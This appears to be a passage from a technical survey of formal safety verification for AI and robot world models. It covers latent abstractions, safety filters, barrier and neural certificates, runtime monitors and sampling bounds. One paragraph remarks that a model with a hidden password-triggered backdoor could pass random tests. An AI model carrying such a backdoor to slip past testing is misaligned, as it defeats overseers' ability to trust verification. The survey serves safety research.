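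In the six-variable system without the obstacle, a grid over the original variables ran for 3,064 seconds and could verify reaching the goal only for states already in it. Compression therefore made a real difference. But the goal was easy to reach, because each step shrinks the three underlying variables by 30% and so moves the system towards the goal at the origin. The version with the obstacle was harder. Only about 40% of starting points in cells that the method had marked as certain to fail led to a collision, and the rest reached the goal safely.

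The robot in the last row moves in a plane, and a neural network steers it using 24 range readings and the direction to the goal. The 26 variables are the robot's two position coordinates and the 24 readings. Since the obstacles never move, the position determines every reading, so only two of the 26 variables are independent. The encoder's learned latent space looked like a flipped and rescaled map of the room.

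Someone who knew the layout of the room and how the sensors worked could have put a grid over the robot's position from the start. Reed and colleagues instead found a suitable pair of variables from data and verified a neural controller without the equations. The experiment does not show that 26 independent quantities can be reduced to two. If three obstacles moved around the room, their positions would add six variables.

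The sampling step is also doubtful for regions that really have many dimensions. Suppose the region is a 26-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the encoder keeps only the first two coordinates, so the encoded region is a disc of radius 1. Most points in the ball land near the middle of the disc, and the farthest of 500,000 random samples would typically be only about 0.8 from the centre. Reed and colleagues' formula gives a margin of less than 0.001 here, so the enlarged shape would miss the outer part of the disc. Their robot test largely avoids this problem because they sampled only physically possible combinations of readings, which depend on just two coordinates.

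Reed and colleagues leave open how to include noise and how to design a controller in the latent space. Their method therefore gives a yes-or-no answer about a fixed controller, while an IMDP gives a probability and can also find a policy. The 99.99% is the confidence that the sampled regions are large enough, not the chance that a run stays safe. The convexity requirement rules out most existing world models because their developers trained the encoders without it.

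### Abstractions with average error bounds

Other researchers do allow for noise but bound the error differently. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a policy an agent has already learned by trial and error. They train an autoencoder on recordings of the policy in action, using a finite set of states as the latent space. This produces a small Markov decision process and a simplified copy of the policy, which standard software can analyse exactly.

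The accuracy of the answer depends on how well the small model predicts the next latent state. For a real state s and an action a, let d(s, a) be the largest difference between the probability that the small model gives to any event in the next step and the true probability. Delgrange and colleagues use its average,

L = average of d(s, a) over the states and actions that the policy visits

To see what this implies, take the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state, in which a failure after k steps counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. Each step adds at most γL to the average error, and errors from later steps shrink by a factor of γ each time. The total is at most

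γL + γ²L + γ³L + … = γL / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the model's answer is wrong by at most 0.099 on average.

That could mean a small error everywhere, or that the model is completely wrong in almost a tenth of the situations the policy meets. The bound doesn't limit the error in a state that makes up one in a thousand visits, because an error of 1 there would add only 0.001 to the average. Accidents often start in rare states, so this type of bound is better evidence about typical behaviour than about disasters. Delgrange and colleagues chose averages because the largest error over the whole state space is often infeasible to measure.

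They also assume that safe and unsafe states never share a latent state. They show how to build an encoder with this property, but doing so requires a correct label for every state. Such labels are easy to get for a spill or a collision, but may not be for an AI assistant's effect on the world.

The first version needed many training steps and a lot of tuning. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) introduced a different training method that produces the simplified policies up to ten times faster and generally gives better abstractions.

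In the proposal for foundation world models, Delgrange argues that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often static. When an agent changes its policy, it visits different states, so an error averaged over the states it used to visit no longer applies. Delgrange wants the agent to update its error estimates as data arrive and use them to limit how far ahead it plans.

Under the proposal, a language model would also respond to unfamiliar situations by writing a new world model as a short program. A model checker would test the program against the specification, and the language model would use any counterexamples to revise it. For example, if a warehouse corridor were blocked, the agent could quickly produce a new model without the corridor. Like any proof about a model, the result would apply to the real warehouse only as far as the program described it accurately.

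### World models that work from images

The robots in these studies used short lists of sensor readings or known physical variables. Household robots rely on cameras, and some of the failures they must avoid, such as spilling the contents of an open bag, are hard to write as equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) addressed the bag problem in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their latent safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that would make a failure unavoidable.

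A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. The filter then needs a value function that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of the average of V(z') }

where z' is the next latent state that the world model predicts. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable whatever the robot does. The equation resembles robust value iteration, but the model's own predictions replace the worst case.

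In one simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many to solve the equation exactly, so they trained a network to approximate V. They tested this approach on a simulated car with only three variables, because an ordinary grid could supply the correct answer for comparison. In another simulation, where a robot arm had to move among objects without toppling them, the team reports 63.6% fewer safety failures than with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. On a real arm, the filter also corrected a human operator's movements to stop sweets spilling from a bag.

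These are good practical results, but they don't include a bound on the probability of failure. Nakamura and colleagues say that even an exact solution would give assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The filter would therefore not protect against a danger absent from those data.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does give a probability. Its encoder reduces each camera image to between 5 and 48 numbers. One image does not show how fast things are moving, so the latent state also includes recent changes in those numbers. The full state has 10 numbers for a two-jointed arm, 24 for an arm carrying a cube, 24 for two arms holding a rope and 144 for pushing a T-shaped block.

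Their planner first measures the world model's prediction errors on recorded transitions. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set a limit that a new error should exceed only with a chosen probability. It then computes a tube around each planned path, wide enough to contain the latent state as long as no error exceeds the limit. The planner adjusts the path until the whole tube is clear of the region that a classifier marks as unsafe. By the main theorem, the latent state stays inside the tube for the whole planned path with probability at least 1 − δ. The planner allows a failure probability of δ/T at each of the path's T steps, which adds up to δ.

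The safety tests used 35 starting points and goals for each of three tasks. The table compares the share of runs that stayed safe with the share under a Nakamura-style filter that Nath's team built for the comparison.

| Task | Latent numbers | Nath's planner | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm avoiding a range of joint angles | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Cube kept below 9 cm | 24 | 94% | 0% |
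| Rope carried over an obstacle | 24 | 100% | 37% |

The planner handled 24 dimensions without difficulty, taking between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per planning step. That would be far too many dimensions for a flat grid, but the planner avoids the grid by examining only the neighbourhood of one path.

The guarantee is much weaker than the results suggest. It assumes that errors during use follow the same pattern as errors in the calibration data. But those data came from expert runs, while the planner chooses its own actions and must obey limits that the experts did not. Nath and colleagues reduce the mismatch by keeping the tube within a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states. They describe the calibration transitions as held out, but according to the appendix, these transitions came from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the world model had trained on those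 transitions, its errors on them would be smaller than on new ones, and the tube would be too narrow.

For the rope, the allowed error rate is 0.4. If that rate applies to a whole path, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying inside the tube. If it applies to each step, the theorem guarantees nothing over the planner's ten steps. The tube calculation also treats the learned dynamics as linear near the planned path, and the theorem has no term for the error this causes. The theorem is about the latent state, so the classifier still has to recognise every dangerous state from its latent point.

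### Dangers that the encoder leaves out

A classifier cannot detect a danger that the latent state does not record. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a pan of wax on a hotplate. A robot arm's safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. With only an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

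The team also measured how much the encoded images revealed about whether the wax was too hot. The colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared images about 80%. A simple classifier using the colour images was still right 87% of the time, mainly because most of the examples were safe. Its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe examples counted equally, so a developer who saw only the 87% figure might have trusted the model.

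Extra sensors can help during training even if the robot will not have them later. Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it still could not determine the temperature, so it lifted the pan at inconsistent times and often earlier than necessary.

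In another test, the robot poured from an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The colour-only model could recognise a spill once it had happened but often failed to predict one. For more than half of the actions that caused a spill, it had predicted a chance below 20%. Kim and colleagues then calibrated the filter to allow about 12% of spills. In the new trials, the robot spilled rice from 14% of the full bottles. But it poured from only 18% of the empty ones, compared with 60% when it also had a touch sensor. Calibration made the filter safer without giving it any more information, so it blocked many harmless actions.

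### When a lossy encoder can still support a proof

Every useful encoder discards something, so the important question is which losses a proof can tolerate. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, found that it depends on how the discarded quantities behave over time. Their main example has two variables,

dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = bx₁ − ax₂

and an encoder that keeps only x₁. The system is safe while h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ is at least zero. Suppose that a is negative, so x₂ tends to grow, and that the control u is always zero. If both variables start at zero, the system stays there and is safe forever. If x₂ starts slightly above zero, it grows exponentially and the system eventually becomes unsafe. But x₁ is zero throughout in both cases, so the encoder's output is identical.

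The latent model predicts x₁ without error, but no monitor that receives only the latent state and the control can distinguish the two runs, however long it waits. Mootz and colleagues prove that no latent certificate exists for this system, because the encoder's output contains no information about x₂, x₂ is unstable, and its effect on safety is unbounded. If x₂ influenced x₁, its effect would eventually show up in the latent state. If its effect on safety were bounded, a sufficiently conservative certificate could allow for it.

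The loss is also manageable when the hidden variable tends to shrink. Suppose x₁ stays at 0.5, b is 1 and x₂ starts between -0.5 and 0.8. A latent certificate that ignores x₂ gives a safety value of 0.5. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so the true value is at least 0.1. With a = 0.5, x₂ can approach 1 and the true value can fall almost to zero, while the certificate still gives 0.5.

Mootz and colleagues call this loss the fiber defect, D. For each latent point, it measures how far true safety can fall below its value at a chosen reference state, among all the reachable states that share the point. Their transfer theorem combines it with the error of the latent model:

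h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

Here γ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, L is the steepest slope of the certificate, and α is a rate that limits how fast the certificate's value may fall. The right-hand side is negative, so the bound does not prove safety by itself. A designer has to build the margin into the certificate and check that the certificate still works.

For linear systems, the answer is almost complete. If safety does not depend on any hidden, growing combination of variables, then under mild conditions a certificate transfers with a finite margin. If safety does depend on such a combination, no continuous certificate exists. Engineers can check from the equations which case applies before they train anything.

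The team also tested 60 learned encoders for a cart that had to balance a pole and stay on a four-metre track. Each encoder reduced four variables to two numbers. Half received ordinary training, and the other half also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the two numbers. The controllers kept the cart on the track for all 30 encoders with the extra requirement and for 29 of the 30 ordinary ones. The estimated margins were small enough to leave a usable safe region for 29 of the encoders with the extra requirement, but for none of the 29 successful ordinary ones.

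The better encoders had a higher model error on average, at 1.29 compared with 0.96, even though their median fiber defect was lower, at 0.03 compared with 0.80. A developer who tried to make a world model safe to verify by reducing its prediction error could therefore be improving the wrong quantity.

The margins came from samples, so they are not proven. The encoders also received the cart's true position and speed, which a camera-based model would not have. Measuring the fiber defect requires knowing the real state and having a formula for safety. Mootz and colleagues leave open how to extend the theory to models with memory, which include many of the world models that robots use.

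### How much caution costs

In practice, developers often have only a log of actions and whether each turned out to be safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how to estimate from such a log how many safe actions a filter must refuse because its encoder loses information. The method groups similar latent states and actions into cells. To accept none of the logged hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every action in a cell that contains both safe and hazardous ones. The share of safe actions that fall in these mixed cells, called the overlap, is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse. A grid abstraction also makes one decision per cell, so the overlap indicates how conservative a grid over the same latent space would be.

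In the test, a ball rolled through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The encoders received the ball's position and speed directly, but the block appeared only in the camera images. The team compared three filters. One used the latent state of an ordinary world model, one used a world model also trained on safety labels, and one used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The team calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

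| | Ordinary world model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent numbers | 192 | 192 | 20 |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The ordinary world model discarded almost all information about the block. Mootz and colleagues tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The model's filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The separate encoder's filter distinguished 86% of the pairs, using about a tenth as many latent numbers.

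All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, even though one accepted 15% of the hazards due to the block. The target is an average over all hazards, and most of those involved walls, which the filter could avoid by using only the ball's position. Calibration also covered only random actions in the log, not the actions a planner would choose. Even if the 2% limit held for every action, adding it up over a 60-action episode would give 120%, so the theorem provides no useful bound for a whole run.

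With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes ending in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. This suggests that a small latent space can hold what matters for one safety question. But the encoder learned only about collisions with walls and the block. Nothing in its training would make it preserve signs of a different danger, such as a slippery floor, unless someone labeled that danger too. An AI that faces many kinds of danger would need either a separate encoder for each or a latent space large enough for them all, and even a latent space of 20 numbers is too large for a flat grid.

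## The case for certificates and sampling instead of grids

A grid method computes a bound for every cell, including many that the system will never visit. Researchers who work on certificates and sampling think most of this computation is unnecessary. A certificate is a function of the state with a few properties that together imply a safety bound, so a verifier only has to check those properties. Sampling means running the policy many times in the model and using statistics to bound how often it fails. Either approach can give a useful bound for a system with 100 variables. But certificates can be hard to find and check, and a sampled bound covers fewer situations than a bound from a grid.

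### Barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function B assigns each state a number that reflects how close the system is to danger. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x;
- from every safe state x, the average of B at the next step is at most B(x) + c.

For a system that starts at x₀, it follows that

P(failure within H steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cH

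We can see why by freezing each run when it enters an unsafe state. The average of B over all runs starts at B(x₀) and rises by at most c per step, so after H steps it is at most B(x₀) + cH. B is at least 1 on each failed run and at least 0 on every other run, so the average is at least the share of runs that failed.

The conditions describe only a single step. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) points out that this makes it possible to bound what happens over time without working out how the system evolves.

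A simple example is the one-variable system x' = 0.8x + w, where the noise w has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the safe set is [-1, 1]. If B(x) = x², the average of B at the next step is 0.64x² + 0.01, which exceeds x² by at most 0.01. A system that starts at zero therefore has at most a 10% chance of leaving the safe set within ten steps. This bound is correct but very loose, as the true chance is below one in 100 million.

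Other functions do much better, and they also work for many variables. For the ring xᵢ' = 0.7xᵢ − 0.1xᵢ₊₁ + noise, we can build a function by adding one term per variable. The absolute values of the two coefficients sum to 0.8, so for the functions below, the total rises by no more than it would for separate copies of the one-variable system. The table gives the resulting bounds on the chance that at least one variable leaves [-1, 1] within ten steps if they all start at zero.

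| Term for each variable | Largest rise per step, per variable | Bound for 7 variables | Bound for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 70% | None |
| x⁴ | 0.00092 | 6.5% | 92% |
| x⁶ | 0.00027 | 1.9% | 27% |
| exp(16x² − 16) | 0.00000007 | 0.0005% | 0.008% |

With the exponential function, a one-page proof shows that the chance of a 100-variable ring failing is less than one in 10,000. A grid with only two cells per axis would need 10³⁰ cells. For seven variables, the bound is about 5 in a million, compared with 33 in a million from verifying each variable separately against a worst-case neighbour.

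A proof therefore does not always have to cover the state space at some resolution, contrary to the pessimist's premise. Chow and Tsitsiklis's lower bound does not apply because the calculation uses the system's equations. But the ring is an easy case, because its dynamics keep pulling every variable back towards zero and its regular structure makes a suitable function easy to guess.

### Searching for a polynomial

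For less convenient systems, a computer has to find the function. The standard method looks for a polynomial and proves each condition by writing an expression as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. For B(x) = x⁴ in the one-variable system, the third condition requires that

x⁴ + c − (0.4096x⁴ + 0.0384x² + 0.0003) ≥ 0

With c = 0.000924, the left-hand side equals (0.768x² − 0.025)², up to rounding. That square proves the condition for every x without any cells. PRoTECT, one of the tools in the competition that Abate and colleagues describe, automates the search and tries polynomials of several degrees in parallel.

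If the degree is fixed, the size of the problem grows only polynomially with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 1,001 terms in 10 variables and about 4.6 million in 100. The sum-of-squares search also solves for a matrix with 66 rows for 10 variables and 5,151 for 100. The larger problem is normally too big for general-purpose solvers, but it is far smaller than a grid over the same variables.

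But the degree may have to increase with the number of variables. In the ring, x⁴ gives a reasonable bound for seven variables and a nearly worthless one for 100. Going from degree 4 to degree 6 in 100 variables increases the number of possible terms from 4.6 million to 1.7 billion. If the degree has to grow in proportion to the number of variables, the number of terms grows exponentially, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. The ring avoids this because its certificate needs only one term per variable, but a search that doesn't use this structure has to consider all the other terms too.

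If the next state is a quadratic function of the current one, a degree-4 certificate leads to conditions of degree 8, with up to 43,758 terms in 10 variables. If a neural network describes the dynamics, the conditions are not polynomials, so someone first has to bound the network with simpler functions. The search can also miss valid certificates, because some polynomials that are never negative cannot be written as sums of squares.

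### Why the bounds tend to be loose

Mathiesen and colleagues note that barrier functions tend to be more conservative than abstractions. One reason is that the formula adds the largest possible rise at every step, regardless of where the system is likely to be. For the barrier x², the largest rise occurs at zero, which is the safest state.

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, obtained tighter bounds by letting the permitted rise depend on the current state. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) applies the same idea to systems that move in discrete steps. For x² in the one-variable example, a state-dependent limit lowers the ten-step bound only from 10% to 9.6%.

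The shape of the function is a bigger problem than the formula. The tightest certificate is the true probability of failure, as a function of the current state and the time left. In the example, that probability is practically zero over most of the safe set and climbs steeply near the edge, and a parabola cannot fit that shape. Finding a tight certificate therefore means approximating the same function that robust value iteration computes on a grid. This is easy if the function has a simple formula, but it may not have one.

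### Neural certificates

Neural networks can represent steep and irregular functions, so many researchers now train a network to serve as the certificate. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for systems that must reach a goal safely with probability at least p. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a function V with these properties:

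- V is never negative;
- V is at most 1 at every starting state;
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- until the system reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − p), the average of V falls by at least some fixed amount ε at every step.

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. If a gambler starts with $1 and every bet is fair or worse, the chance of ever having $20 is at most 1 in 20. Similarly, if V starts at 1 or below and tends to fall, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With p = 95%, V is at least 20 in every unsafe state, so the system reaches one with probability at most 5%. The fixed decrease ε prevents the other runs from continuing forever without reaching the goal. Unlike the bound B(x₀) + cH, this guarantee does not weaken as the time horizon grows.

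Two programs usually construct the certificate. A learner trains the network, and a verifier searches for states that violate one of the conditions. If the verifier finds any, the learner adds them to the training data and retrains the network. The learner can adjust the policy at the same time, which makes it easier to find one that has a certificate.

The verifier has to check a continuous range of states, and often uses a grid again to do so. Žikelić's team evaluate the network at grid points, with every state within a distance τ of some point. At each point, they require the average of V to fall by more than τK, where K limits how much the change in V can differ between nearby states. This margin ensures that V also falls on average at the states between the points. But halving τ multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ, just as in a grid abstraction. In experiments with two-variable systems,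 they proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple linear system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding obstacles.

The grid must be especially fine when the required probability is high. To prove 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so it may be very steep. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In one of their numerical examples, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser along each axis. They also found a way to compute a tighter upper bound on how steep the networks are.

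With both improvements, Badings and colleagues proved success probabilities of 99.9999% on four two-variable benchmarks in under three minutes on average. They reached the same probability on one three-variable benchmark in about eight minutes, and 99.99% on another. On a four-variable system, they proved up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts. The logarithm greatly reduces the computation needed to prove high probabilities, but it doesn't change how that computation grows with the number of variables. They acknowledge that neither a fixed grid nor a branching search, which keeps splitting regions until it can decide each one, scales well as variables are added.

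### How far proven neural certificates reach

The more recent *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into training. It divides the state space into cells and computes how badly the network could violate the conditions anywhere in each one. Training minimises the total of these worst cases. When the total reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate and needs no further check. The method splits cells where violations remain and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions comfortably.

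They measured how the computation required grows on geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process whose noise is proportional to its current state. Every result in the table is for a proven success probability of 95%.

| Variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 min |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 h |

An earlier method they tested ran out of memory with three variables, so this is a clear improvement. But going from four variables to five multiplied the time by 27. At that rate, six variables would take about five weeks and seven more than two and a half years. The team also trained a controller and certificate together for a tilt-rotor aircraft's transition from near-hover to forward flight. Training took almost 23 hours, even though the model had only three variables.

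Certificates for systems without random noise have reached slightly higher dimensions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes a benchmark with six variables and another with eight. The older tool FOSSIL, which alternates between training and checking, found a valid certificate in 70% of attempts on the six-variable benchmark and 80% on the eight-variable one.

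The word "certificate" can therefore be misleading. In computer science, it often means evidence that is easy to check. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, warn that their use of the word does not imply this. A network may satisfy all the conditions for a 100-variable system, but it is no use as a proof if nobody can confirm that it does. So far, neural certificates for noisy systems have been proven only up to about the number of variables that a flat grid can handle.

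### Checking only where the system goes

One alternative to checking a certificate over a full grid is to check it while the system is running. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, compare the computation the two approaches require. If a single axis needs 100 grid points, a full check in 20 dimensions needs 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰. Checking along a path of similar length needs only about 100 points, however many variables there are.

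Nobody knows the system's path in advance, but it is often possible to bound the region it could reach in the next few seconds. Their monitor repeatedly computes such a region and checks the certificate inside it. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning early enough for a backup controller to take over. They demonstrated the method on a satellite approaching another spacecraft.

This makes the check require much less computation, but developers no longer know before deployment whether the certificate holds everywhere. The system also needs a backup that is safe from any state where the monitor might raise the alarm. A satellite may be able to back away, but stopping an AI agent halfway through moving money or changing a database could itself be harmful.

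A monitor can also test whether the world behaves like the model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the certificate's value will fall by less than it should. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 100. If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the monitor runs forever.

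In their example of a robot climbing a hill, the model gives the robot a 25% chance of slipping at each step. If the monitor always stakes half of its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot actually slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 50 steps. The monitor partly answers the objection that a world model may be wrong, because it doesn't need an accurate model of the real environment. But it uses only past events, so it cannot warn of a single sudden disaster.

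### Counting failures

Sampling avoids certificates altogether. A rollout is one simulated run of a policy in a model. Suppose that we run N independent rollouts and none of them fails. If the true probability of failure were q, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − q)ᴺ ≤ e^(−qN)

This is at most δ whenever q is at least ln(1/δ)/N. With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is therefore below

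ln(1/δ) / N

The number of variables does not appear in this formula, so a bigger model does not change how many rollouts we need, though it makes each one slower.

To show with 99.9% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million runs, we need about 6.9 million rollouts without a failure. These would take under two hours in a simulator that completes 1,000 per second, but 13 years on a physical robot whose runs take a minute each. If we allow one failure, the number of rollouts rises to 9.2 million. For the 100-variable ring, about 89,000 rollouts without a failure would match the bound from the exponential certificate.

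This method takes by far the least computation for large models, but its guarantee is weaker. It applies to only one policy, so developers have to start again after any retraining. They can also test several policies, but if they try 1,000 and keep one with a clean record, they need about 13.8 million rollouts of each policy to have the same confidence in their choice.

The guarantee also applies to only one distribution of starting states and events. Suppose a policy always fails from a particular set of starting states, which the simulator picks once in ten million runs. The policy would probably pass the test above, and its average failure rate would be below one in a million. But anyone who could choose the starting state could make it fail every time. A grid abstraction would give those states their own low bound, and no certificate could cover every starting state for such a policy.

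For an AI system, the difference matters most when someone is trying to make it fail, or when it behaves differently in situations that testers are unlikely to produce. A model with a hidden backdoor that responds only to a certain password could pass any number of random tests. Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that testing can miss the most serious failures therefore also applies to tests in a simulator.

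### Rare failures

Some failures are so rare that even a fast simulator would hardly ever produce one. Abate and colleagues call these cases particularly challenging and give a nuclear meltdown and a collision between two passenger aircraft as examples. Plain sampling needs 6.9 billion rollouts to show with 99.9% confidence that a failure has a probability below one in a billion.

Importance splitting makes such events easier to study by dividing the path to failure into stages. For aircraft, the stages could be successively smaller distances between the planes. The program runs many simulations until some reach the first stage, copies those, continues the copies with fresh noise until some reach the second, and so on. Multiplying together the fraction of simulations that reach each stage from the one before gives an estimate of the probability of failure.

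If a one-in-a-million failure has six stages, each with a 10% chance, 1,000 runs per stage would ideally give an estimate with a standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs for the same precision. The tool hpnmg, which simulates systems that combine continuous change with sudden events, can automatically work out a measure of progress towards failure.

Importance splitting is reliable only if its stages match the ways the system fails. Suppose two aircraft usually collide after a gradual approach but sometimes after a sudden control fault. A program that concentrates on gradual approaches may never simulate the fault, and its estimate of the collision probability would then look precise but be far too low. Importance splitting also normally gives an estimate with a margin of error, rather than a bound that holds with a known confidence for any system.

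Another method, importance sampling, changes the noise to make failures more common, then weights each run to correct for the change. This can work very well if the changes target the few variables that matter, but changing every variable brings back a version of the curse. For example, increasing the standard deviation of each of 100 independent noise variables by 50% makes the weights so uneven that the effective number of runs falls by a factor of about 100 million.

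### Certificates checked on samples

Sampling can also replace the most computationally demanding part of checking a certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an acute need for more scalable ways to verify certificates and reports that some researchers have replaced exact solvers with statistical guarantees based on the training samples.

Kong's team provide a good example, using a technique called the scenario approach. They first train a network in the ordinary way and then fix everything except its last layer. They draw N random states and adjust the last layer so that the conditions hold at all of them, which is a linear optimisation problem that standard software can solve quickly. With confidence 1 − δ, the conditions then hold everywhere except on a set of probability at most ε, provided that

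N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + m) / ε

where m is the number of adjustable weights. The number of state variables does not appear here either.

For a ten-variable system, the sampling method used a million sampled states and took 94 seconds on a single processor thread. The method for proven certificates took 32 hours on a five-variable system. The sampled certificate gives a success probability above 99.999%, and its conditions hold outside a set of probability at most 0.013%, with 99.9999999% confidence.

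The certificate implies nothing about the real success probability unless the conditions also hold inside the remaining set. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the set as very small. But in high dimensions, a set with very little volume can still be wide. If the samples are uniform, a box with 0.013% of a ten-dimensional region's volume can be 41% as wide as the region along every axis. In 100 dimensions, it can be 91% as wide. Such a box could contain all the starting states or lie across every route to the goal. A system might therefore spend most of its time where almost no samples were taken.

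Sampling states from actual rollouts can reduce this risk, because the states the system visits most often are then sampled most often. The guarantee then depends on the policy and the starting distribution, as does the guarantee from counting failures, and counting failures directly is often simpler.

Conformal prediction, which Nath and colleagues used to calibrate a planner with up to 144 latent numbers, relies on an even simpler argument. Suppose we record how close a robot comes to an obstacle in each of 999 runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,000. The chance that it comes closer than every previous run is therefore at most one in 1,000. The argument holds for any number of variables and any distribution, and needs no equations.

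But the figure is an average over all the sets of 999 runs we might have recorded, so the true chance could be higher with an unlucky set. The argument also fails if the new run comes from different conditions, such as a busier room or a planner that exploits errors in the model. Conformal methods can adjust for some such changes, but only if we know roughly how the conditions have changed.

### Finding a policy is harder than testing one

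Rollouts can test a given policy with little computation, but they do not directly give the best policy or the highest achievable probability of safety. Robust value iteration computes both. Bray showed that Rust's randomized algorithm, which had seemed to offer a way to do the same for many variables, works only when nearly all of the variables behave like fresh random draws.

Sampling more states from the regions that the system is likely to visit does not help. Bray (2021), in *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density*, proved that the same logarithmic limit on the number of variables that depend meaningfully on the past applies whatever distribution the algorithm draws its random sample of states from. Changing the distribution changes how the other variables have to behave, but they still have to be nearly memoryless.

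Counting failures in random samples avoids the curse of dimensionality. The abstract of a talk by Bray, *Randomness Does Not Break the Curse of Dimensionality Unless the Dynamic Program Is Trivial*, concludes that we should not consider randomness a countermeasure against the curse at all. That is fair to say of Rust's algorithm, but too broad as a general claim.

A planner can even choose good actions by sampling. In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng described one that simulates a tree of possible futures from the current state. It tries every action several times, then does the same from each resulting state, and so on. The size of the tree does not depend on the number of variables, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions, ten samples of each and ten steps, the tree has about ten trillion branches.

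Developers can avoid both problems by finding a policy with whatever training method works best, and only then running rollouts to bound how often it fails. They will not know whether a safer policy exists, but a safety case rarely needs to show that.

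## Disagreement over how much must be modelled and how it is structured

Factored models, component-by-component proofs and compression work best when a safety question involves few variables, or when most of the variables barely affect each other. Whether these methods can handle rich world models therefore depends partly on how the world is structured. People disagree about how many variables a worthwhile guarantee has to cover and how strongly those variables interact.

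### What proponents want to model

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover every effect relevant to safety, but they don't think it has to be a complete model of the world. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. Most of their eight examples are specific tasks, such as translating code from C to Rust or allocating computers in a data centre. For the code translator, the world model only has to describe the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do. A few examples are much broader, such as a medical agent that would need a model of the human body and a climate agent that would need a model of how the climate responds to interventions.

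*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) proposes a narrower scope for the approach. Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, thinks it suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think it is a promising way to build a safe chatbot, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It is also a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out in a large group. But if developers can produce many verified applications, each for a narrow domain, together they could still cover a lot of useful work.

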